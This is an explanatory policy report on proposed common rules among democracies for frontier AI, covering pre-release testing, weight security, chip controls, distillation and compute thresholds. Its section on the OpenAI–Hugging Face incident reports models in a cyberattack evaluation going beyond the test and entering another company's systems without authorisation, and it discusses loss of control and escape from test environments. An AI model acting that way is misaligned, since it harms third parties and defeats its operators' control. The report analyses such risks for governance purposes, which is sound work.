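# Proposed common rules among democracies for frontier AI: pre-release testing, weight security, chip controls and limits on model copying

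## What frontier AI rules try to control, and why the question became urgent in 2026

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, called frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. Until 2026 those companies mostly decided for themselves how to test a model, how closely to guard it and when to put it on sale, and the few American laws on the subject mainly required them to disclose what they had done. In 2025 and 2026 several AI companies and policy researchers proposed stricter, matching rules that a coalition of democracies would adopt together. The rules would cover testing before release, protection against theft, the supply of advanced chips, and the copying of models through their outputs, and no existing body is responsible for all four.

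### How companies build and sell a frontier model

To train a frontier AI model, a developer runs tens of thousands of specialised chips or more in data centres for weeks or months. The software processes text, computer code and images, predicts what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, to make the next prediction slightly better. In later stages, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its answers and adjusts the weights again, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a programmer. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outside observers roughly estimate that the largest recent runs used around 10²⁷ FLOP, or a one followed by 27 zeros.

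Training a frontier model produces a file that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, yet fits on a few hard drives. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it, including by removing any tendency to refuse requests that the developer trained into it.

Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. A customer sends text, gets text back, and pays by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, Anthropic set a price of $25 per million tokens sent to one of its models and $125 per million tokens received. Selling access this way lets the developer monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This greatly benefits outside researchers and small firms, but the developer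 cannot take the weights back. Even when the weights stay private, a competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model on them so that it acquires some of the same abilities, a practice known as distillation.

Rules could act at four points along this path.

| Point of control | What a rule would do | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Require a licence to export advanced chips and the machines that make them | A rival state, or a developer outside the rules, trains a comparable model |
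| Stored weights | Set security standards for the developer's computers and staff | A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an insider steals a finished model |
| Release | Require tests for dangerous abilities before sale, with a power to block | A developer sells a model that helps attackers or that nobody can reliably control |
| Outputs | Deter the mass collection of a model's answers | A competitor copies the abilities cheaply and leaves out the safeguards |

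A rule that covers one stage does very little about a failure at another. Testing a model before release does not help if someone has already stolen it, and a chip licence does not stop a developer from selling a dangerous model in its own country. Publishing a model's weights defeats most of these controls, because anyone can copy the weights without stealing them, the developer cannot cut off a user by closing an account, and the release cannot be reversed.

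### Which countries hold the supply chain

Most frontier models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all based in the United States. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and France has Mistral. China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier, and its leading companies publish the weights of many of their models. Chip design is also concentrated in the United States, home to Nvidia, AMD and Google, which designs chips for its own use.

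Almost none of these companies manufactures its own processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory that sits beside them. The factories depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make much of the other equipment.

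So half a dozen democracies could, if they agreed, largely decide who gets the means to train a frontier model. But each controls a different part of the industry. A Dutch law on pre-release testing would apply to American developers only for what they sell in the Netherlands. An American ban on exporting chipmaking tools is much less effective if the Netherlands and Japan don't join it.

### The four risks

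Most of the proposals name the same dangers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three.

The cyber risk is the easiest to explain. A model that finds software flaws quickly will find them for attackers to exploit as well as for defenders to repair. With biological weapons, the fear is that a model could give someone without specialist training the kind of help that once took a team of experts. The public case for this risk is weaker. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber ones, and none of the events that shaped the debate in 2026 involved a pathogen.

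Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Automated AI research, in which models help to design their successors, is an indirect danger because it shortens the time available for dealing with all the others. A testing body that needs three months to assess a model can keep up if a much stronger one arrives each year, but struggles if the interval drops to four months.

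### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic, the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line about five million times without detecting the flaw.

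Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before similar models became common. By June, the company was reporting more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity and admitting about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

These figures come from the company that made the model, and they measure flaws found rather than attacks carried out. But the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg patched the flaws the model found in their software, so at least those were real. How the model was released mattered as much to the argument about rules as what it could do. A private company judged its own product too dangerous to sell, chose who would get it and set the terms. All eleven outside launch partners were American. A bank in Japan or a power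 company in Germany had no right to be included, and a competitor with a similar model would have been free to sell it to anyone.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI describing a similar case. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant encryption. The dangerous knowledge existed inside both companies before either had offered the models to customers.

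### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported a break-in. On July 21 OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI had been testing how well several models, including one not yet released, could carry out cyberattacks. The test took place in a restricted research environment, according to *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026), and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. The models went beyond the test and entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation.

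Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, conceded that no one was hurt and economic damage was minimal, but argued that more capable agents behaving the same way could have caused a catastrophe. Similar, milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued instead that the problem was less a rogue AI than self-serving hype, which leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

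Klonick's scepticism has some support, since OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards and set them to carry out attacks. But OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The proposals use "loss of control" to mean that a system acts against its operators' intentions and that the operators cannot stop it. The models met the first condition, but it is harder to judge from outside whether OpenAI could have stopped them.

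The incident is also weak support for the rules that people invoked it to justify. It happened during development, so a test required only before release would have come too late. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. The bill's draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out, although *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as following the breach. The bill's reporting duty also covers only a short list of grave events, and only when they occur outside structured testing,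 so OpenAI might not have had to report the breach that the sponsors cite.

### How fast the models are improving

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided evidence on automated research. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's comparison that there was as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

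The calculation uses an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

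The phrase "well-specified tasks" matters because developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, but much less easily on work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers, the staff found none of them useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a doubling on benchmarks need not double the pace of discovery.

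Outsiders cannot settle the matter by checking the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is probably the year's best evidence against relying on disclosure alone, since METR found the public report too mild even though Anthropic had invited outsiders in.

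### From disclosure to binding rules

In 2025 the preferred policy was disclosure. California and New York passed transparency laws for frontier developers, which Amodei's company, Anthropic, supported. The reasoning was that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might miss them, while published test results would help legislators write better-targeted laws later. By mid-2026 Amodei held that it was time to write those laws.

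Many people inside the industry had become uneasy too. In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automated research could push AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing such research, but did not yet ask it to slow anything.

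In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Companies that ask for regulation deserve some suspicion, since a large developer can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than a small one. Senators of both parties also demanded information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. But even narrow attempts in Congress to regulate technology companies have collapsed over the years, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

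At a Senate hearing on September 30, members disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The objection that it would applies most strongly to rules that one country adopts alone. This explains much of the design of the coalition proposals, which would hold competitors in allied countries to matching rules and use chip controls to slow competitors in China.

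## The main proposals and how their parts depend on one another

Academic proposals from 2023 and 2024 set out much of the detail of how to enforce AI safety rules through trade, including who would inspect whom and what would happen to a country that refused. The companies that began calling for such rules in 2026 brought urgency and influence, but their proposals are much vaguer about how one government would make another keep its commitments.

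### Two academic designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Member states would agree on minimum standards, and each country's own regulator would apply them to the companies on its territory. The organisation would check only whether the country as a whole met the standard. Similar arrangements already exist for civil aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls. The design suits governments that host frontier developers, because foreign inspectors would not need to enter the laboratories. Trager and colleagues worried that states might otherwise use a monitoring body to gain access to a developer's technology.

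Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialised chips there. An import ban that broad would be hard to enforce, since a customs officer cannot see which model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues also included an option to require countries, after some lead time, to write these penalties into their own law before they can be certified. Normally each government hopes that another will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this option the penalties would apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them. The plan does not cover AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

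Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, went further and described four institutions:

- **National regulation** of models above a threshold of training compute, then about 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, and regulators might eventually approve both the run and the release.
- **An International AI Agency**, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set common standards, share the benefits of the technology and, much later, inspect data centres.
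- **A Secure Chips Agreement**, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
- **A US-led partnership** of allied governments and companies, which would carry out frontier training runs jointly in heavily secured facilities.

Under each proposal, the reward for joining is access to chips. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model, and a country that refused could not import them. Belfield argued that the threat of losing access would last because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country could not rely on a stockpile. Restricting these chips would disturb little ordinary trade, since they make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Many steps in their supply chain have only one to three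 companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Belfield expected the agency to start with American allies and without China, and recognised that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the arrangement. The nuclear model also took a long time to develop. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but its members settled on a model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

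### What the companies proposed in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper on competition with China, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. In one scenario, as Jones (2026) summarises it, democracies keep a decisive lead by tightening export controls and disrupting distillation. In the other, China reaches near-parity through gaps in enforcement and industrial-scale copying of models.

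OpenAI followed on June 2 with *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for American law that would turn the state transparency laws into a federal framework that overrides them. CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before public release. But it could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI's capacity to keep up limits how effective such a requirement can be.

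The blueprint also calls for protecting unreleased weights and tightening export controls, but these measures do not mention distillation. For allies, OpenAI suggested compatible safety frameworks, trusted channels for sharing information and coordinated responses to serious incidents. These requests are modest, and a government could meet most of them without passing a law.

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is the fullest statement of the coalition idea. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate the rules Amodei wanted at home, including mandatory testing, government power to block releases, and strong security for weights. They would also defend one another with AI, spread its economic benefits, cooperate on job losses and reject its use for repression. The group would begin with like-minded democracies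 and admit other countries as they met its standards. The Decoder, a technology news site, called this Cold War logic.

The essay does not name a body to run the coalition or describe a way to check that members keep their promises. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the main pressure to comply would be the wish to stay in the coalition. The essay also leaves out distillation. The policy framework that Amodei's company released with it addresses distillation only by requiring developers to have a channel for reporting distillation attacks to a government agency.

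By September the aim had changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of the models as well as test them before release. The second of the essay's three steps, "Democratic Coordination", asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, gives the detail:

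- Regulation would cover every American frontier developer, so that none lost business by slowing down.
- The companies would agree on voluntary standards in parallel, with the government as mediator and a waiver from antitrust law, because competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.
- The main tool would be capability checkpoints. A model able to break out of the usual restricted test environments, for example, would need certified evidence about its alignment before release.
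- Amodei preferred checkpoints to caps on training compute or on the use of AI inside the companies, which developers could more easily game.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described this step as "(self-) regulatory" and argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants governments to require of others. The September wording gives some support to the "(self-) regulatory" description, since it makes companies responsible for coordinating. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recast the step as governments and industry working together and outlined principles for legislation, but that legislation is American. The closest thing to common rules for the companies so far is also American. Six of them signed a White House accord on September 29, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a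 set of voluntary commitments.

| Proposal | Testing before release | Weights | Chips | Copying through outputs | Pressure on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | National regulators apply international minimum standards | Precautions against leaks through inspectors | Optional export controls | Named as a future risk | Import bans |
| Belfield, 2024 | Independent tests, later a power to refuse release | Security rules that tighten over time | Exports only to compliant countries | No institution for it | Loss of chip supply |
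| OpenAI, June 2026 | Mandatory, without a power to block | Protection of unreleased weights | Tighter export controls | Absent from the measures on weights and chips | Compatible rules and shared information |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Mandatory, with a power to block | Strong security standards | Free sharing inside, denial outside | Only in the accompanying framework | Benefits of membership |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Capability checkpoints | Action against theft | No advanced chips or tools for China | Action against distillation | Left mainly to talks between governments |

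The broadest proposals have the least enforcement, though some of the missing means of enforcement may come from other sources. In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on technical ways to verify compliance.

### Why the parts need one another

In Amodei's September essay, the safety rules depend on the lead over China. In Parekh's summary, democracies can slow down only as far as that lead allows, and the window is three to five years. Suppose the coalition's best models are twelve months ahead of any outside rival, and its rules slow development by three months a year. If nothing slows the rival, the lead lasts four years. A test that only delays the sale of a model uses up less of the lead, because the developer can train the next model during testing.

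Theft can end the lead much sooner, and it bypasses testing. Testing can also make theft easier because, as Belfield noted, testers may need access to the weights. So a coalition that required testing but neglected security would give spies more places to steal weights from.

Copying weakens chip controls in a different way. A company with too few chips to develop a frontier model from scratch may still be able to train a smaller one on a frontier model's answers. It then gets some of the benefit of chips it was not allowed to buy. It still needs chips to serve the copied model to millions of users, so export controls remain partly effective.

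Chip controls provide only time, which is of no use unless developers spend it on testing, security and research into how to control their models.

Some of these links are much better established than others. Stolen weights escape testing because of how the technology works, although how often thieves would succeed is a separate question. There is also good evidence that computing power matters. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier, and was far more capable. But Belfield treats continued dependence on compute as an assumption, and concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the scheme much less attractive. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is a reason for caution about that assumption. The finding does not show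 that chips have stopped mattering, since the AI systems that now help with research also run on them.

It is harder to say how much of the lead the export controls created. Anthropic credits both the controls and American and allied innovation, and Amodei calls the controls a major contributor, but neither shows how large the lead would be without the controls.

The weakest step in the argument is probably the last, that more time would make AI safer. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, spent on alignment research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to teach researchers much, whereas current models misbehave in ways worth studying. This is plausible, but he is predicting the results of research that nobody has done yet.

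The value of the lead is also disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which abilities count, how long an advantage would last, or how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. If Bauschard is right, chip controls are less valuable than their supporters think, and the coalition can safely slow down more than Amodei allows.

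Timing is a problem on any of these views. Belfield thought the four institutions might take years or decades to build. A coalition with three to five years to act would have to start with whatever a few governments can enact quickly, and leave most of the inspection system for later.

### A two-country example

Even governments that agree about the risks may fail to act on them, because the country that tests a model pays for the work while other countries share the benefit. In a hypothetical example with two countries, A and B, each country's testing costs it 5 and gives both countries a benefit of 3. If both test, each receives 6 and pays 5, for a net gain of 1. If only A tests, A loses 2 and B gains 3. If neither tests, both get 0.

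A is better off not testing whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if B tests, and 0 instead of −2 if B doesn't. B reasons the same way, so neither tests, although both would be better off if both did. Promising to test doesn't help unless something binds them to the promise. Companies face the same problem, which is why Karpf doubts voluntary monitoring. Banks have government supervisors on their premises only because the law requires it.

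Now suppose a country that tests can restrict market access for one that doesn't, which lowers the excluded country's payoff by 4.

| What the countries do | Result without a penalty (A, B) | Result with a penalty of 4 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only A tests | −2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| Only B tests | 3, −2 | −1, −2 |
| Neither tests | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A now gets 1 by testing and −1 by refusing, so it tests. If B does not test, A still gets −2 by testing and 0 by refusing, so it refuses. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both countries test and one where neither does, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

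A does better by testing only if it thinks B is more likely than not to test. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. A's average payoff is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, if it tests and −*p* if it refuses, so testing is better when *p* is above one half. With a penalty of size *F*, the threshold is 2/*F*, so a penalty of 8 would lower it to a quarter. However large the penalty, the threshold stays above zero, because a country that tests alone always loses 2.

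Trade restrictions usually also hurt the country that imposes them. If A loses 1 by shutting B out, the threshold with a penalty of 4 rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

These numbers apply when the countries choose at the same time. If A can pass a law first, and B can see that A will enforce it, B's best reply is to test, and A ends up with 1. Without the penalty, A would lose 2 by going first. This is a good reason to start with a small group, as Trager and colleagues suggested, and to write laws that take effect in each country once the others have passed theirs. Trager and colleagues also proposed making enforcement a condition of certification, which would make countries more likely to actually impose the penalty.

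Real countries differ more than A and B do. Most frontier developers are American, so the United States would bear most of the cost of testing, while a country with no developers would get much of the benefit without paying. The United States also designs most of the chips, so a threat to cut off chip supply would work least well against it, even though its cooperation matters most. A threat to restrict access to European and Asian customers would work better. If a government thinks protecting its own citizens is worth more than testing costs, it should require testing regardless of what other countries do. The example therefore describes a real obstacle only if governments see testing as a burden that mainly helps other people.

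### Where international rules help most

Countries can cooperate on some parts of AI policy without agreeing on all of them. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2024) compares nine policy areas using four reasons to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to countries with laxer rules, governments with unequal capacity to regulate, and a need for systems to work together. It finds a strong case for cooperating on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk-management protocols, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and tracing the origin of online content. The case is weaker or mixed for data privacy, the sources of training data, reducing bias, and the distribution of chips.

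The result for testing fits the two-country example, since a dangerous model sold in one country can do harm in another. The result for chips is harder to reconcile with the coalition proposals, most of which give chips a central place. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A chip embargo needs the few countries that control the supply chain and would gain little from a hundred others, while a testing rule is weaker if developers can find a country without one.

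The same reasons apply to weight security and distillation, though neither is among the nine areas. A model stolen from a careless developer in one member country threatens every member, so a common minimum standard for security is valuable. Someone who wants to copy a model can buy access through whichever country has the weakest customer checks. By contrast, bias in a hiring system mostly harms people in the country where an employer uses it, so a national regulator can deal with it alone.

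## Deciding which models the rules would cover

The coalition would have to agree on which models its rules cover before its members' testing and security rules could match. If the European Union requires tests for a model and the United States does not, there may be no American test result for Europe to accept. If members set different thresholds, a developer could also keep a model just under the higher one and sell it wherever the rules allow.

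Most laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models to cover. Developers reserve chips before a large training run, so they know roughly how much computation a model will take before anyone can measure what it can do. A high threshold also exempts most universities and small companies without anyone having to inspect their models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an imperfect proxy for capability, but the most suitable one at present.

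### Estimating training compute

For a standard language model, a good estimate needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

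Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 4% below the threshold of 10²⁶ in American state laws. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over the American threshold too.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model had two trillion total parameters and used 400 billion for each token, a developer who put the total into the formula would overstate the compute fivefold.

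The European Commission also accepts an estimate of training compute based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one of its examples, about 25,000 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would take 90 days to train the model. A regulator could use this method to check a developer's figure against its records of chip use.

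Neither method is exact, and the Commission allows an error of 30%. For the example model, that gives a range of 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 12.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole range is above the European threshold, but California's threshold falls within it, so it would be unclear whether California's law applied.

### The thresholds in law and in the proposals

The EU's legal test is based on capability. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model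 is less capable than the law presumes, but not that safeguards have made it safe enough to exempt. The developer's duties, which include evaluating the model, continue while the Commission decides.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases the model. Only "large" developers, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.

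New York and Illinois use the same two figures. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit of large developers.

No federal law yet sets a threshold for which models are covered. OpenAI's blueprint for such a law leaves the threshold undefined, and the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the blueprint's promise to protect startups depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance. The framework that Anthropic released with Amodei's June essay uses the EU's compute threshold and adds a test of company size.

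| Rule | Training compute | Size of developer | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption | No test | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in revenue | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
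| OpenAI's blueprint | Undefined | Audits for "large" developers | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Proposal |

The largest recent training runs, at around 10²⁷ FLOP, exceed every threshold in the table. The disagreement is over the next tier down, mostly over how many models a testing body would have to handle. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but the law firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so even this higher threshold would keep the number small for only a few years.

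Governments would also have to agree on how to count computation. Suppose an earlier model of the same size generated ten trillion tokens, and the developer kept one trillion as part of the example model's training data and discarded the rest. Generating a token takes about a third of the computation of training on one, so generating all ten trillion took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission counts all of that, including the discarded text, unless the data is public. Its total is therefore 1.04 × 10²⁶. The state laws count the training run and later modifications but do not mention generated data, so an American developer could argue that its total is still 9.6 × 10²⁵. With a shared threshold of 10²⁶, the rules could cover the model in the EU but not in the United States.

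### Where compute misleads

A compute threshold has the same virtues and faults as a speed limit. Some people drive dangerously below the limit and others safely above it, but a number is much easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows this comparison from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and describes several cases where a rule failed because it relied on a proxy for the real danger. One is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union planned a missile that would come down before completing a full orbit, so that it never legally entered orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that covered such missiles until 1979.

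The laws count the compute used in the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, but a developer who applies the 6ND formula only to the initial training data will undercount the total. Because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can grade, such as hacking exercises, two models with equal compute totals can also differ widely in what they can do.

None of the thresholds includes the compute used to run a model after training. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates a million tokens to solve one hard problem, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of its training compute. A user who can pay for thousands of attempts at the same problem might get better results from a model below a threshold than a user with less money gets from a model above it.

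Better training methods also make a fixed compute threshold outdated, though more slowly. If they halve the compute needed for a particular ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the fourth. Meanwhile, as chips improve, more ordinary models cross that threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

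Distillation is probably the most serious problem, because a company could use it deliberately to stay under the threshold. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens of a larger model's answers takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If the example model generated those answers, that would add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of less than half the EU threshold. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model. A small copy usually does worse than the original on hard tasks, but it may keep enough of the abilities that worried regulators.

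The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments removed that provision.

### Alternatives to a compute line

Legislators could name the abilities that worry them and cover any model that has them. This approach fits the purpose of the rules most closely, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A weak test may also miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. The Institute for Security and Technology found no accepted measure for loss of control or for AI that speeds up its own development. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own capability thresholds, so two companies could reach different conclusions about similar models.

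The EU compares each model with the most advanced ones instead of listing abilities, so its rule continues to cover the frontier as models improve. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after better models appear, and a purely relative test could eventually stop covering it.

An agency can also designate models one by one. The European Commission has this power, and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lists criteria for using it, such as the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. Designation is the best available remedy for a small but dangerous model, because officials can act on evidence regardless of how much compute was used. But it is slow. When the Commission designates a model for its capabilities, the resulting duties begin only when the developer receives the decision, so the model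 can stay on sale while officials build their case. Unless coalition members agreed to follow one another's designations, each would have its own list.

Covering companies instead of models would remove the need to classify every release. Revenue is easy to check, but a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover such a company. It would also spare most of Anthropic's smaller competitors, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules to burden them. The state laws also lag, because they don't count a company as large until the year after its revenue crosses their threshold. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and might need further legislation.

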